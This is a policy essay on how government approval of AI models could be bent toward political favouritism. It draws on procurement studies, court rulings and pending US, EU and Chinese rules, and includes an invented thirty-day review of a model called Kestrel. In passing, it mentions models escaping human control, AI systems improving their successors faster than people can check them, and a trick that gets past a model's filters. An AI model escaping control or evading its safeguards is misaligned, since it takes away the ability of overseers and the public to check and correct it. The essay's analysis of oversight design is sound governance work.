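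Officials can evade published criteria by adding a condition after the applications arrive, as Hungary's Media Council did to Klubrádió, or by recording one applicant's small mistakes and ignoring another's. They can also move a case across a threshold. Coviello, Guglielmo and colleagues found in *Procurement with Manipulation* that Italian public buyers set the value of many contracts just below the limits that would have restricted their choice of procedure. Only offices under appointed officials did this, not those under elected ones.

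The AI framework has its own threshold, which the director of the National Security Agency applies, according to the law firm Pillsbury. Because the test is classified, no outsider could tell whether a politically favored company's model that scored just under the threshold had been scored honestly.

### The price of strict rules in Italy

Strict rules also bind honest officials who know which contractor does good work. Italy has tested how much this matters. After bribery scandals in the early 1990s, it pushed public buyers towards open auctions, which any certified company could enter. For works below €300,000, buyers could more easily use a private procedure with at least 15 invited companies.

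Coviello, Guglielmo and Spagnolo (2013) compared contracts on either side of that limit in *The Effect of Discretion on Procurement Performance*. A project worth €295,000 should be much like one worth €305,000, so a sudden jump in results at the limit is probably due to the rule. They began with 12,136 public works from 2000 to 2005, each worth between €200,000 and €500,000. Road contracts clustered suspiciously just under the limit, perhaps because a road is easier to split into two contracts than a building. They therefore relied on building projects, about 29% of the sample.

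Above the limit, where buyers had less discretion, a company that had already won from the same buyer was much less likely to win again. The main estimate was a drop of about 90% from an average chance of 9.6%, though some other versions of the calculation gave a drop about half as large. The number of bidders, the winning discount and cost overruns did not change measurably.

Contractors who won repeatedly finished their work with about 15% less delay than other contractors, even though repeat wins can look like cronyism. The published version of *The Effect of Discretion on Procurement Performance* concluded that discretion did not worsen the results the economists could observe and may have improved them. This held when they controlled for local corruption. In a summary on the economics site VoxEU, they warned that discretion might do more harm in countries less tightly regulated than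 Italy. Their measures would also miss favoritism if a buyer kept choosing a friend who was a competent builder.

Decarolis, Fisman and colleagues looked for corruption more directly in *Rules, Discretion, and Corruption in Procurement* (2020). Italy's domestic intelligence agency gave them a confidential list of people it suspected of corruption. They matched the list to the owners and top employees of companies in more than 200,000 auctions for roads and public buildings from 2000 to 2016. Companies with at least one suspect won 17% of the contracts.

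Suspect companies were no more likely to win when officials chose whom to invite than in open auctions. But the chance that a suspect company won rose by 1.9 percentage points, or 11%, when officials invited fewer bidders than the law required, and by one point when they could judge bids on quality as well as price. Officials on the list were 2.9 points more likely to use one of these two riskier methods. But towns with a suspect official used them less than other towns, which the researchers read as a sign that honest supervisors were restricting discretion where they distrusted it.

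Italy later raised the limit for invitation procedures in steps, to €1 million by 2011, and these procedures grew from 10% of auctions in 2006 to 60% in 2012. The researchers estimated that, as a result, suspect companies won only 0.05% more contracts and delays fell by 14%. They concluded that Italy was probably allowing too little discretion. In the 2025 version, Decarolis and colleagues stress that discretion was associated with corruption only where officials had restricted competition.

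The list records suspicions of crime rather than convictions, and it doesn't cover party loyalty. The evidence on loyalty is less reassuring. Another Italian study, cited by Decarolis and colleagues, found that after a 2011 reform widened discretion over contracts for larger works, companies with local politicians among their managers or shareholders won a larger share of those contracts. In the Czech Republic, *Political donations and the allocation of public procurement contracts* (2019) found that party donors won more contracts only under the less regulated procedures.

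Competition between bidders seems to have kept Italian officials' discretion mostly harmless. A company seeking approval for an AI model applies alone, so there is no rival bid to show that an official has made an odd choice. The Italian results are therefore a weak argument for leaving AI approvals to an official's judgement, though they are a fair warning that rigid rules can cause delays.

### Written reasons

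A judge or an auditor can test a written reason against the facts, as the court did when it threw out the preference for radio stations run by their owners. Officials evade the duty to give reasons by using stock phrases or by writing the explanation later, as the Pentagon did after Hegseth had announced its label on Anthropic. Favours usually take the form of approvals, so approvals need reasons as much as refusals do, but the Trade Representative gave none for the tariff exemptions it approved. A law requiring officials to sign and date their reasons before a decision takes effect would also help.

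The defence site War on the Rocks published a proposal for a narrow emergency power over AI models, with written findings, strict time limits, proportionate remedies and judicial review. It separates testing a model from the power to act on the result, so an official who wanted to block a harmless model would have to contradict someone else's test report. A careful official could still give a plausible security reason for a political decision, and written reasons alone would not reveal the political motive.

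### Deadlines with approval by default

Approval by default lets an applicant proceed if the government does not answer by a deadline, so an official cannot block an application by ignoring it. American drug companies may start testing a new drug on people 30 days after applying, unless the Food and Drug Administration puts the trial on hold. Merging companies usually wait 30 days and may then complete the deal, unless the government demands more information or goes to court.

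None of the approvals in the table took effect automatically when the government missed a deadline. BIS often missed its own deadlines for steel decisions and could still refuse requests afterwards. Export licences have a 90-day timetable, but an exporter who hears nothing by day 90 still has no licence.

Officials can get around a default that takes effect at a deadline by asking for more documents, which often pauses the deadline. They can also suggest that the applicant withdraw and refile, and an applicant who fears a refusal will usually agree. Allowing only one request for information, with a pause of at most a week, would make this harder.

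The serious objection to approval by default is that an overworked office might let a dangerous model through. Officials could still block a model with a signature and a reason, so the risk depends on whether the office has enough testers. Approval by default would not have helped Anthropic in June, because Fable was already on sale when Lutnick's letter arrived. The rule would have to cover withdrawals too, so that a ban lapsed after a week or two unless officials renewed it with evidence.

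### Logs of private contacts

After the television scandals, courts banned secret approaches to officials. In 1976 Congress wrote that ban into the Administrative Procedure Act for formal hearings. In many of its less formal proceedings, the Federal Communications Commission lets companies visit officials privately but makes them file a public summary within two working days.

The export control exemption in the U.S. Code's *Administrative procedure* (2024) covers the section containing the 1976 ban. If Amazon's chief executive did call the White House about Fable in June, no rule required anyone to tell Anthropic.

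A log of that call would have shown whether the caller described a weakness or complained about a competitor, and would have let Anthropic reply before the ban. It would not have stopped the call, and should not have, because companies ought to report dangerous weaknesses they find. The log could omit technical details and, for a time, the names of independent researchers, who may fear being sued.

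Logs fail when they cover the wrong people. A log that covered BIS but not the president's staff would have missed Jensen Huang's meetings with Trump about chips. Callers can also go through a friend or a lobbyist, and summaries can be too vague to reveal anything. The Miami case came to light because Congress put witnesses under oath, which suggests that a false entry should carry a penalty.

### Appeals and judicial review

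Four days before the ban on Fable, Just Security predicted that courts would quickly stop any AI permit system without a legal basis. Commerce avoided this by citing an export law and lifting the ban after 18 days, before a judge could rule on whether the law applied. In the Pentagon dispute, Anthropic got a provisional order 17 days after it sued, so a court can act about that fast when a company sues immediately and the law allows the claim.

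Export law gives companies few ways to contest a licensing decision. They have a right to a formal hearing if they face a fine for breaking the rules, but not if they need a licence. Appeals within Commerce go to the head of BIS, who in Anthropic's case was Jeffrey Kessler, a subordinate of the man who had signed the letter. Concern about the fairness of these procedures dates back to at least 1991, when the Administrative Conference of the United States, which advises the government on procedure, published *Fair Administrative Procedure and Judicial Review in Commerce Department Export Control Proceedings*. Congress nevertheless kept the exemption for licensing when it rewrote export law in 2018.

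In March 2025 the administration tried to widen the exemption when Secretary of State Marco Rubio issued a notice classing trade controls as foreign affairs, which the Administrative Procedure Act largely leaves out. Lawyers quoted in Export Compliance Daily's *Notice Removing Trade From APA Review Ultimately Subject to Court Review* (2025) said judges would decide for themselves what counts as foreign affairs. The notice matters most where a law does not say whether courts may review a decision, so a law on AI approvals would need to state plainly whether they can.

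Judicial review can miss favours, because a company that gets an approval it did not deserve will not sue, and its rivals may be unable to show that the approval harmed them. This is why nobody challenged the 15% payment on Nvidia's chips. The Center for American Progress wants disclosure, access to the courts and a way for Congress to override a decision on an AI model, whichever legal power the president used. Congress could override a decision without anyone having to sue. But it rarely acts within weeks, and the president's own party may control it.

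### Independent commissioners after *Trump v. Slaughter*

For most of the last century, Congress protected some regulators by allowing the president to dismiss them only for a stated cause, such as neglect of duty. In March 2025 Trump dismissed Rebecca Slaughter from the Federal Trade Commission, which polices competition and consumer fraud. According to NPR's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026), the only explanation she got was that her service did not fit the administration's priorities.

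On 29 June 2026, the day before Commerce lifted the controls on Fable, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 for Trump. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) sets out the court's reasoning. The Constitution gives "the executive power" to a single president, and writing binding rules, deciding cases inside an agency and suing in the government's name all use that power. Anyone who uses it must answer to the president, who must therefore be able to dismiss them at will. The court overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 decision that had allowed for-cause removal protections.

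A commission that approved AI models would be using executive power on this definition, so Congress probably could not protect its members from dismissal. On the same day, the court kept that protection for governors of the Federal Reserve, the central bank, because of its "distinct historical tradition", which a new AI regulator would lack. The court left open whether the president may directly dismiss lower officials appointed by a department head. The ruling may also affect the judges who hear cases inside agencies.

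One argument for the majority's view is accountability, since voters can remove a president but not a commissioner. Justice Sotomayor replied in dissent that Congress had been creating independent agencies since 1887, and that the ruling would leave courts and agencies in "chaos". In the older cases, independence was never enough. Television commissioners accepted gifts and lunches from applicants in the 1950s, and the members of Hungary's Media Council had nine-year terms but all came from one side. Protection from dismissal helps a commissioner who wants to resist the president, but it does little when the president or a friendly parliament has chosen the members carefully.

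Congress can still require procedures, such as a quorum (a minimum number of members present) or more than a bare majority. On a five-member commission with three members from the president's party, a four-vote rule would require one opponent to agree to every refusal. A president could respond by dismissing the opponents and leaving their seats empty, so the commission could not decide anything. The effect would depend on what happens to applications when the commission doesn't act. The president could block every new model if they are refused by default, but if they are approved by default, dangerous models would be approved along with the rest.

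Justice Gorsuch, who agreed with the result, noted that Congress would probably need a veto-proof majority to take powers back from such agencies later. Safeguards are therefore much easier to include in the law that first creates an approval power.

### Inspectors general and statistical audits

Inspectors general can read files that outsiders cannot, and the one at Commerce found the unrecorded steel meetings. But they can only recommend changes, and the president can remove them. In January 2025 Trump dismissed about 17 of them at once without giving Congress the 30 days' notice that the law requires. A judge later ruled the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate the inspectors general.

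Even an inspector with every file needs enough decisions to compare. Suppose officials approve 60% of applications from companies friendly to the president and 30% from critical ones that are equally deserving. The number of cases needed in each group is:

*n* = [1.96 × √(2*p̄*(1 − *p̄*)) + 0.84 × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))]² / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

Here *p*₁ is 0.6, *p*₂ is 0.3 and *p̄* is their average, 0.45. The value 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% when officials treat both groups alike, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the gap if it is real. The numerator is about 3.78 and the denominator is 0.09, so the auditor needs about 42 cases in each group. For the four-point gap that researchers estimated for Republican donors in the tariff data, the formula gives about 1,400 per group.

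A list of early users might include 42 firms of each kind. OpenAI's first list of about 20 was too short, but about 200 firms had access to Mythos through Anthropic's own programme by June. An auditor would also need the names of the firms that were refused, and many firms have no visible politics.

There are too few developers to test statistically for political favouritism. With five friendly companies and five critical ones, a standard test for small samples would detect a gap between approval rates of 60% and 30% only about one time in twelve. Counting several models from each company adds little, because a company out of favour is usually out of favour for all its models. An auditor could measure days of delay instead of approvals, which gives more information per case, but would still mostly have to compare the files side by side. Those files would be easier to trust if testers scored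 each model without knowing who made it.

### Auctions, lotteries and the Lithuanian donation ban

In an auction, the highest or lowest bid wins, so officials don't choose the winner. Lithuania buys most of its public goods and works through sealed-bid auctions open to any company, and a national office monitors the process. Baltrunaite (2017), in *Political Contributions and Public Procurement*, tested whether political donors still did better.

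Lithuania banned companies from giving money to parties and campaigns from 1 January 2012. Baltrunaite combined the donation records with 250,000 contracts from 2008 to 2013 and 600,000 bids from more than 8,000 companies. In the 40 months before the ban, companies that had donated won contracts more often than others, by a steady margin. The gap disappeared after the ban, as donors' chance of winning fell by five percentage points relative to other companies. The 2020 journal version has the same estimate.

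Officials probably favoured donors by leaking information about rival bids. If they had been tailoring tenders to donors, the ban should have reduced the number of tenders that donors won as the only bidder, but it had little effect on that number. Donors did win less often where several companies bid. Before the ban they more often won by narrow margins, and afterwards they lowered their bids. A company that knows its rival will bid 100 can bid 99, but without that information it might have to bid 80 to be sure of winning.

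Baltrunaite estimated the cost at almost 1% of national income. Public purchases were 14% of the economy, donors won 29% of contracts, and their prices fell by 24% after the ban. Multiplying these gives 0.97%. This assumes that the whole price fall came from lost favours, so the estimate is probably too high. The same law also lowered the limit on individual donations and gave parties state funding, so the study can't separate the effects of the three changes. But it shows that donors can gain even under sealed bids and close monitoring.

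The nearest American equivalent would be to ban companies with pending applications from donating to a president's projects, such as an inauguration, a library or a White House ballroom.

Selling approvals would not work for AI models, because the highest bidder may have the most dangerous one. Approvals also aren't scarce in the way television channels are, since releasing one model doesn't prevent the release of another. But if officials limit early access to, say, 100 security firms, they could choose by lottery among all those that meet published conditions. To keep out speculators like those in the mobile-phone lotteries, each corporate group should get only one entry and should lose its place if it tries to sell it.

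### General permissions in place of single licences

A general permission lets anyone who meets its conditions go ahead without asking for approval. The Commerce Department moved some steel products to general exemptions in 2020, and the August framework reportedly leaves out open AI models. The importers and developers covered by these changes have no application pending, so they have less reason to please officials.

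Export law already has a general permission for widely distributed software, and according to Harvard Law Review, Anthropic might plausibly have relied on it for Fable. But Commerce can still single out one company with an "is informed" letter. Officials can also limit a general permission to named recipients and let it expire, as they did for two Emirati chip buyers, so the recipients still have reason to please them.

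A wide permission may let a dangerous product through, so officials need a way to withdraw that permission. A rule could require them to withdraw it at the same time from every model with the same test result. Under that rule, if Anthropic was right that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could do what Amazon had made Fable do, Lutnick could not have banned Fable's foreign users without banning GPT-5.5's too. OpenAI would have had a strong reason to ask for the evidence. But officials choose the test, and could pick one that only the disfavoured model fails.

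### Secret evidence

Officials object that published criteria and open appeals would show attackers where the defences are weak. Governments already have several imperfect ways to handle this problem.

A classified annex lets officials publish part of a document and keep the rest secret. Congress uses one for its yearly intelligence act, and members can read the annex in a secure room. For an AI model, officials could disclose publicly that the model can break into a defended network without help, and describe the network in the annex. But they also decide what goes in the annex, and may hide an embarrassing reason for the decision there.

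Lawyers with security clearances can read secret evidence on a client's behalf. They do this for prisoners at Guantánamo Bay, but may not tell them what they have read. Britain has used "special advocates" in closed immigration hearings since 1997 under similar limits. In 2009 its highest court ruled that the government must tell people under anti-terrorism restrictions enough of the case against them for them to answer it. An AI laboratory is better placed than a prisoner, because some of its engineers hold clearances. But the government grants clearances and can take them away. In March 2025 Trump ordered agencies to suspend the clearances of lawyers at Perkins Coie, a firm that had worked for Hillary Clinton's campaign. A judge struck the order down two months later, which would be too late to help a laboratory in a 30-day review.

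Judges can also hear secret evidence in closed hearings, but these are a poor check unless someone there has the job of arguing against the government. The court that approves foreign intelligence surveillance usually hears only from the government. It approved all four applications to monitor Carter Page, a former Trump campaign adviser. In 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general found 17 significant errors and omissions in those applications.

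Public evidence is often enough for courts to review national security decisions. President Obama ordered Ralls, a Chinese-owned company, to sell wind farm projects near a Navy site in Oregon. In 2014 the D.C. Circuit ruled that Ralls should have seen the unclassified evidence and had a chance to answer it. In January 2025 the Supreme Court upheld the law that forced a sale or ban of TikTok, and said it had not used the secret evidence the government had filed.

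### An invented review, from day 1 to day 30

In this hypothetical case, a company called Alder, whose chief executive has criticised the president, has finished a model called Kestrel. Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* (2026) explains that under the real executive order, a developer can ask the government whether an unfinished model will count as covered. The invented rules keep that step, cover public release as well as early access, and add the safeguards above.

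On day 1 Alder submits Kestrel and gets a dated receipt, which starts the review period. The published standard requires a review of any model that can break into a defended company network without human help. The testers receive Kestrel under a number instead of its name. On day 4 they report that it meets the standard for review, and Alder's cleared lawyer reads the report the same day.

On day 6 the head of a rival company phones a White House aide to say that Kestrel's filters are weak. The aide has to log the call and pass it on. By day 8 Alder has a summary of the call, and on day 10 it replies that the rival is exaggerating. The testers find that the rival is partly right, because one trick gets past the filters. On day 12 the agency sends Alder a preliminary finding, with two public pages and a secret annex.

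Alder has nominated 120 early users. Ninety are hospitals, banks and utilities, which qualify automatically under a general permission. The other 30 are security firms competing for 10 places. Six fail the published conditions and get a written reason, and on day 14 officials draw lots among the remaining 24.

On day 17 Alder submits a better filter, and by day 20 the testers have failed to get past it. On day 21 an official proposes holding Kestrel back until the government has repaired its own computers, a reason that is not in the published standard. The official could ask for an emergency hold instead, but it would have to cover every model with the same test result, including the rival's, which is already on sale. The official drops the idea.

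On day 24 the testers recommend release. The head of the agency, whom the president can dismiss, neither signs nor refuses. The deadline passes at the end of day 30, and Alder puts Kestrel on sale the next morning. To block the sale, the head would have had to sign a finding that contradicted the testers' report, and a judge could have read both documents that week.

The president could still cancel Alder's other federal contracts or start a tax inquiry, and none of these rules would apply. A company that earned much of its income from the government might decide before day 1 that its chief executive should stop criticising the president.

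## What AI laws and bills say about approval

The safeguards in the invented Kestrel review would need an act of Congress, and by early December 2026 Congress had not passed one. Members had put forward three main bills on frontier models, and Anthropic had circulated its own draft. In the August letter that Sen. Schiff's office published, five senators wrote that a predictable process for evaluating models "requires a statutory framework". But a statute can also leave room for favouritism, depending on who decides, by what criteria and how fast, and on whether a company is given reasons for the decision and can challenge it in court.

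The three bills hardly differ on who decides. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that all of them would create a regulator in the Commerce Department. The president can dismiss the Commerce Secretary at will, and since *Trump v. Slaughter* Congress probably could not let an official with more protection from dismissal decide instead. The bills differ much more on who has to prove what.

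### The FRONTIER Act

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act in July with two more members from each party, as LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows. Obernolte and one of those four members, Scott Franklin, had signed the June letter asking Lutnick to justify the Fable ban. Trahan released a summary of an updated version in November, but Obernolte has not formally joined that version. The clauses described here come from the July text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026).

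Companies would not need approval to release a model, but the Commerce Secretary could issue an emergency order against one that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". A risk is catastrophic if the model could foreseeably help to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or destroy more than $1 billion of property, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping with a weapon, committing an attack or crime without real human oversight, or escaping control. "Imminent" means that the risk is "present or impending", so, read literally, the harm itself could be years away.

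This is far more precise than "national interest" or "severe economic harm", but it would not have settled the argument over Fable. Anthropic's defence was that other models could do the same things. The bill excludes information that people can already get elsewhere, but other AI models don't count as a source. The Secretary could therefore ban one company's model for answers that a rival's model also gives, and nothing in the emergency section requires the Secretary to treat the two equally.

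The Secretary must apply any published testing methods before making a full finding of danger. This requirement has no effect if the Secretary has published none, so an official who wants more discretion has a reason not to publish any.

An order would go through two stages. The Secretary first issues a provisional order, normally after giving the company notice and a chance to fix the problem, though the Secretary can skip both if the danger is urgent enough. The company has ten days to request a hearing, and the Secretary has 30 days to decide. The Secretary must show the company everything the order is based on and prove that "adequate evidence" supports it. A provisional order lasts at most 45 days. A final order requires written reasons, lasts 90 days and can be renewed any number of times, each time on a fresh finding.

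Unlike the export act, the bill would let a judge cancel a final order for being arbitrary, and the judge would have to set a timetable within ten days of the lawsuit. But no court could review a provisional order until a final one replaced it. A company losing $10 million a day, as in the earlier invented example, could lose $450 million over 45 days before a judge looked at the evidence. The Fable ban, which lasted 18 days, would have fitted within that period. If the Secretary let the provisional order lapse, a judge might never review it.

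The bill makes an exception for claims that the section itself, or the Secretary's authority under the act, is unconstitutional. A company's claim that the Secretary was punishing it for its speech would fall outside that exception, so the company would apparently have to wait to sue. Under current export law it could sue immediately. Courts usually require very clear wording before they conclude that Congress has barred constitutional claims, so a judge might hear the case anyway, but the drafters could easily clarify the text.

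Other provisions would help a disfavoured company. An order would have to state what would end it, and the Secretary would have 14 days to answer a request to lift it. Congress would get a copy of the order within three days. The Secretary would have to publish final orders and the reasons for lifting any order, so other companies would learn what had satisfied the government, which they did not learn after June.

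An order may also restrict access for "particular persons or categories of persons", as Lutnick did in June with a list attached to a letter. This lets officials block a dangerous group without banning everyone, but it also lets them exempt their friends.

The most ambitious clause makes the emergency order the only way for any federal official, "including the President", to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could sue if an official used any other method. The clause would probably prevent a second Fable letter, but an official could avoid it by giving another reason, such as military intelligence or the Pentagon's supply chain. Only developers can sue, so the clause would not help a customer whom officials had removed from a laboratory's list.

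### Evaluators and their licences

The bill requires companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years to undergo assessments by private evaluators, called independent verification organisations. A company could cite these evaluators' reports if an official called its model dangerous. But a new Under Secretary of Commerce would license the evaluators and could revoke their licences, so an evaluator might hesitate to contradict the department.

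*FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026) describes the Under Secretary's rulemaking power as narrow, and the rules must go through public comment. The Commerce Secretary would appoint the Under Secretary without a Senate vote. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* calls this strange because the Senate confirms all the department's other under secretaries. It traces the arrangement to an earlier draft that gave the job to the director of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. A confirmation hearing would at least let senators ask a nominee under oath about promises to the White House.

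A government can also show favouritism by not enforcing the rules against a friendly company. The July text lets state attorneys general sue the largest developers for breaking the evaluation rules, so a state could act if the federal government did not. But if the federal Attorney General then sued over the same breach, the state's case would pause. A federal Attorney General friendly to the developer could sue, settle for a small sum and perhaps leave the state with nothing to pursue.

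Policy Gradients' favourable review, *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*, says the July text would also override new state laws on risk disclosure, audits and incident reports. According to Hashim and colleagues, by December none of the three main bills overrode stronger state laws.

### The MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act

Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, Targeted News Service reported. The bill would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues write that it would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does.

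Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary must sign an order and describe a danger to stop a model, but under a licensing law the government can stop one by not answering the application. The MONITOR Act's main protection is that independent organisations, not officials, would evaluate the models. If a model passed, the evaluators' report would make it harder for an official to justify refusing it.

There is a serious safety case for licensing. Nobody can recall a model whose weights thousands of people have downloaded, and criminals who have used a stolen or copied hacking tool cannot unlearn it. A regulator that can act only after release may be too late. Licensing would allow review before release, as the Food and Drug Administration examines a drug before patients take it.

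Representatives Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican, released an outline of the SAFE AI Act on 19 November (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026)) and have since published a discussion draft. The act would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before they are deployed, even internally. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block any that seemed unacceptably dangerous.

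Evaluators on site would see problems that a visitor would miss, and the company they examine could not fire them. But they would know whose model they were testing, so the blind scoring in the Kestrel example would be impossible.

The draft would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation make companies limit how fast their models' abilities, or the resources that go into them, may grow. This addresses the danger that AI systems improve their successors faster than people can check them. But a lenient limit would be worth far more to a company than an early release. If officials let one laboratory double its computing power every year but held an equal rival to 50% growth, after three years the first would have eight times its original computing power and the second about 3.4 times. A law could prevent such unequal treatment by applying the same limit to every company above a published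 size.

The draft's timing is a problem for both safety and fairness. Most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months, but the Secretary could issue emergency orders halting models almost immediately. For more than a year, the Secretary could stop a model before the safety standards meant to guide that decision were in place. The companies were in much the same position in June 2026.

### Anthropic's draft and the court test

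On 16 October Politico published a bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. Under the bill, the government could block a model only by persuading a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. According to The Next Web, evaluators would not need a licence, so officials could not reward or punish them by granting or withholding one.

Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argued that Anthropic's draft bill was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and would arguably make it harder than it is now to stop a dangerous model. Hashim thought Anthropic's business interests were outweighing its safety concerns, and feared that passing a weak law would prevent a stronger one from passing.

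The criticism is strongest where a danger is serious but uncertain. For example, a model might have a 2% chance of helping someone cause an attack that kills 10,000 people within the next year. The expected toll is 200 deaths, which would justify a long delay. But a judge who read "imminent" in its ordinary sense might well refuse to block the model, because the attack probably won't happen and nobody can say when it would. Judges also know less about AI than the testers do, and a company can hire better-paid experts than the government can.

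One reply is that courts can block dangerous publications quickly. In March 1979 the government sued to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about how a hydrogen bomb works. A federal judge issued a temporary order within days and a longer one later that month, even though no attack was imminent. The government dropped the case in September after others had published similar information. Requiring officials to convince a judge also protects a company from an official with a grudge. On the public evidence, the government would have struggled to get a court order against Fable.

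Hashim objects mostly to a high standard of proof, but the protection against favouritism comes mostly from the judge. Congress could keep the judge and lower the standard, for example by letting a court block a model that poses a "substantial" risk of mass death. It could also let officials stop a release for three or four days while they prepared their case. Anthropic had lost its best product because of a letter, so it had an obvious interest in both a high standard of proof and a requirement to go before a judge.

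### The White House Accord

On 29 September Trump and several companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI in general. Reuters reported in December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

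Outside auditors could help make approval fairer by producing evidence that does not come from officials. But the reported commitments all come from the companies, and none requires the government to publish its criteria, explain a refusal or treat similar models alike.

The Accord also gives no agency new power to punish a company for missing a deadline. The Federal Trade Commission can sometimes sue a company for deceiving its customers if it breaks a public promise, but the president can now dismiss the commissioners who would decide whether to sue. A company might also worry that officials would remember the missed deadline when they reviewed its next model.

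Two weeks before the signing, Schiff (2026) argued in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* that Congress should require independent monitors at every company. A legal duty would cover firms that did not sign, and would remove any favor a company might gain with the White House by signing.

### Europe's threshold and China's register

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 presumes that a general-purpose model has "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The FRONTIER Act's threshold for a frontier model is ten times higher, at 10²⁶. Developers can check for themselves whether a model exceeds these thresholds, and officials cannot change them to suit one applicant.

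A European developer whose model crosses the threshold must notify the European Commission within two weeks, and may argue that the model is an exception. Unless the Commission agrees, the developer must assess and reduce the model's risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. It does not need approval to release the model. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. EU courts can review the fines.

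The threshold is crude, since a small, well-trained model can be more dangerous than a large, poorly trained one. The law therefore lets the Commission add models below the threshold, using published factors such as their abilities and number of users. The Commission can also make a developer restrict or withdraw a model where this is "necessary and appropriate", a phrase almost as loose as the American "national interest". Favouritism in Europe would more likely be leniency. In 2023 France, Germany and Italy resisted strict rules for such models, partly to protect European companies like the French laboratory Mistral.

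China's registration rule for generative AI applies to services offered to the public, not to internal use. Officials at the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, examine each service before registering it, so registration amounts to approval. Much of the standard is public, including some numerical thresholds. A 2024 technical document from a government standards committee told providers to keep at least 2,000 test questions and to get acceptable answers to at least 90% of a sample of 1,000.

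The same document lists content that violates "core socialist values" among the risks to test for. Publishing that criterion does not stop officials from rewarding loyalty, because loyalty is part of the test. The regulator publishes a list of the services it has registered but not of those it has refused. In June 2025 the Financial Times reported that the regulator had stalled an application from Apple and its partner Alibaba as relations with Washington worsened. Outsiders could not tell whether the service had failed the test or the regulator was retaliating over trade.

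### What the American constitution allows

Courts are especially suspicious of prior restraint, a government order that stops speech before anyone hears it. In June 1971 the Nixon administration sued to stop the *New York Times* from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. The administration won a temporary order the same day but lost in the Supreme Court 15 days later.

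The government can sometimes require a permit for speech, but it must set clear standards for granting one. In *City of Lakewood v. Plain Dealer* (1988), an Ohio city let its mayor decide each year whether a newspaper could keep its vending boxes on the sidewalk, on any terms the mayor thought necessary. The Supreme Court struck the rule down even though the mayor had not refused anyone. The justices reasoned that a newspaper that needed a permit might soften its coverage, and that no court could detect this afterwards. The same reasoning applies to an AI company that drops a critical blog post before a review.

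When a permit depends on what the speech contains, *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965) adds more conditions. The Court required Maryland's film censors to decide quickly, go to court if they wanted to ban a film, and prove their case there.

Courts have not settled whether these rules protect AI models. A chatbot's answers look like speech, and people have a right to receive information. But the government may regulate dangerous conduct, such as a model breaking into a bank's network. In May 2025, at an early stage of a case about a teenager's death, a federal judge in Florida declined to treat a chatbot's output as protected speech.

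The closest precedent involves the same export rules that Lutnick used. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, wanted to publish the source code of an encryption program, and the government required a licence. In 1999 a panel of the federal appeals court for the western states ruled for Bernstein because the rules gave officials almost unlimited discretion, set no firm deadlines for their decisions, and denied exporters access to court. The full court withdrew the ruling to rehear the case, and the government then relaxed the rules, so the ruling is not binding. But the panel's objections would apply equally to the Fable letter.

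If models count as speech, the MONITOR Act would be the bill most vulnerable to a legal challenge, because every advanced model would have to wait for permission. The FRONTIER Act's 45 days without a judge would also be hard to defend. Anthropic's draft comes closest to what *Freedman* required. The government's best defense would be that it is testing models for hacking and weapons skills, regardless of the opinions they express. Courts are more lenient toward permit rules that ignore the speaker's message, but they still expect standards that a judge can apply.

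The president also needs authority from Congress. In 1952 the Supreme Court stopped President Truman from seizing steel mills during the Korean War because no statute allowed it. In February 2026 it ruled that an emergency-powers law did not let Trump impose tariffs. An AI licensing system based only on an executive order would fail for the same reason. Legislation would remove this objection, so a vague bill could leave companies with less protection than they have now.

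### Room for favouritism and power to stop a model

| Text | Must a release wait for approval? | Who can stop a model |
|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act | Yes | The Commerce Department, by withholding approval |
| SAFE AI Act draft | Government testing comes first | The Commerce Secretary, if the model seems unacceptably dangerous |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | No | The Commerce Secretary, for an imminent catastrophic risk |
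| Anthropic's draft | No | A court, if the government proves an imminent catastrophic risk |
| White House Accord | No | Nobody, under the Accord itself |
| EU AI Act | No | The European Commission, where "necessary and appropriate" |
| China's rules | Yes, for public services | The internet regulator |

Among the American texts, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE draft would leave the most room for favouritism. The MONITOR Act makes every release depend on a government decision, and the SAFE draft also gives the government influence over a company's growth. The two texts are also the best suited to catching a dangerous model before anyone can copy it. A firm deadline and quick access to a judge would remove much of the room for favouritism.

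Anthropic's draft and the Accord have the opposite weakness. Under either, officials could do little to favour their friends, but also little about a model that was likely to cause a disaster at some unknown date. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus around laws that require companies to write and publish their own safety plans. California's 2025 law works this way. It penalises companies that break the rules, but no official approves models. Such laws give officials almost no favours to hand out, but they rely on companies to judge when to stop.

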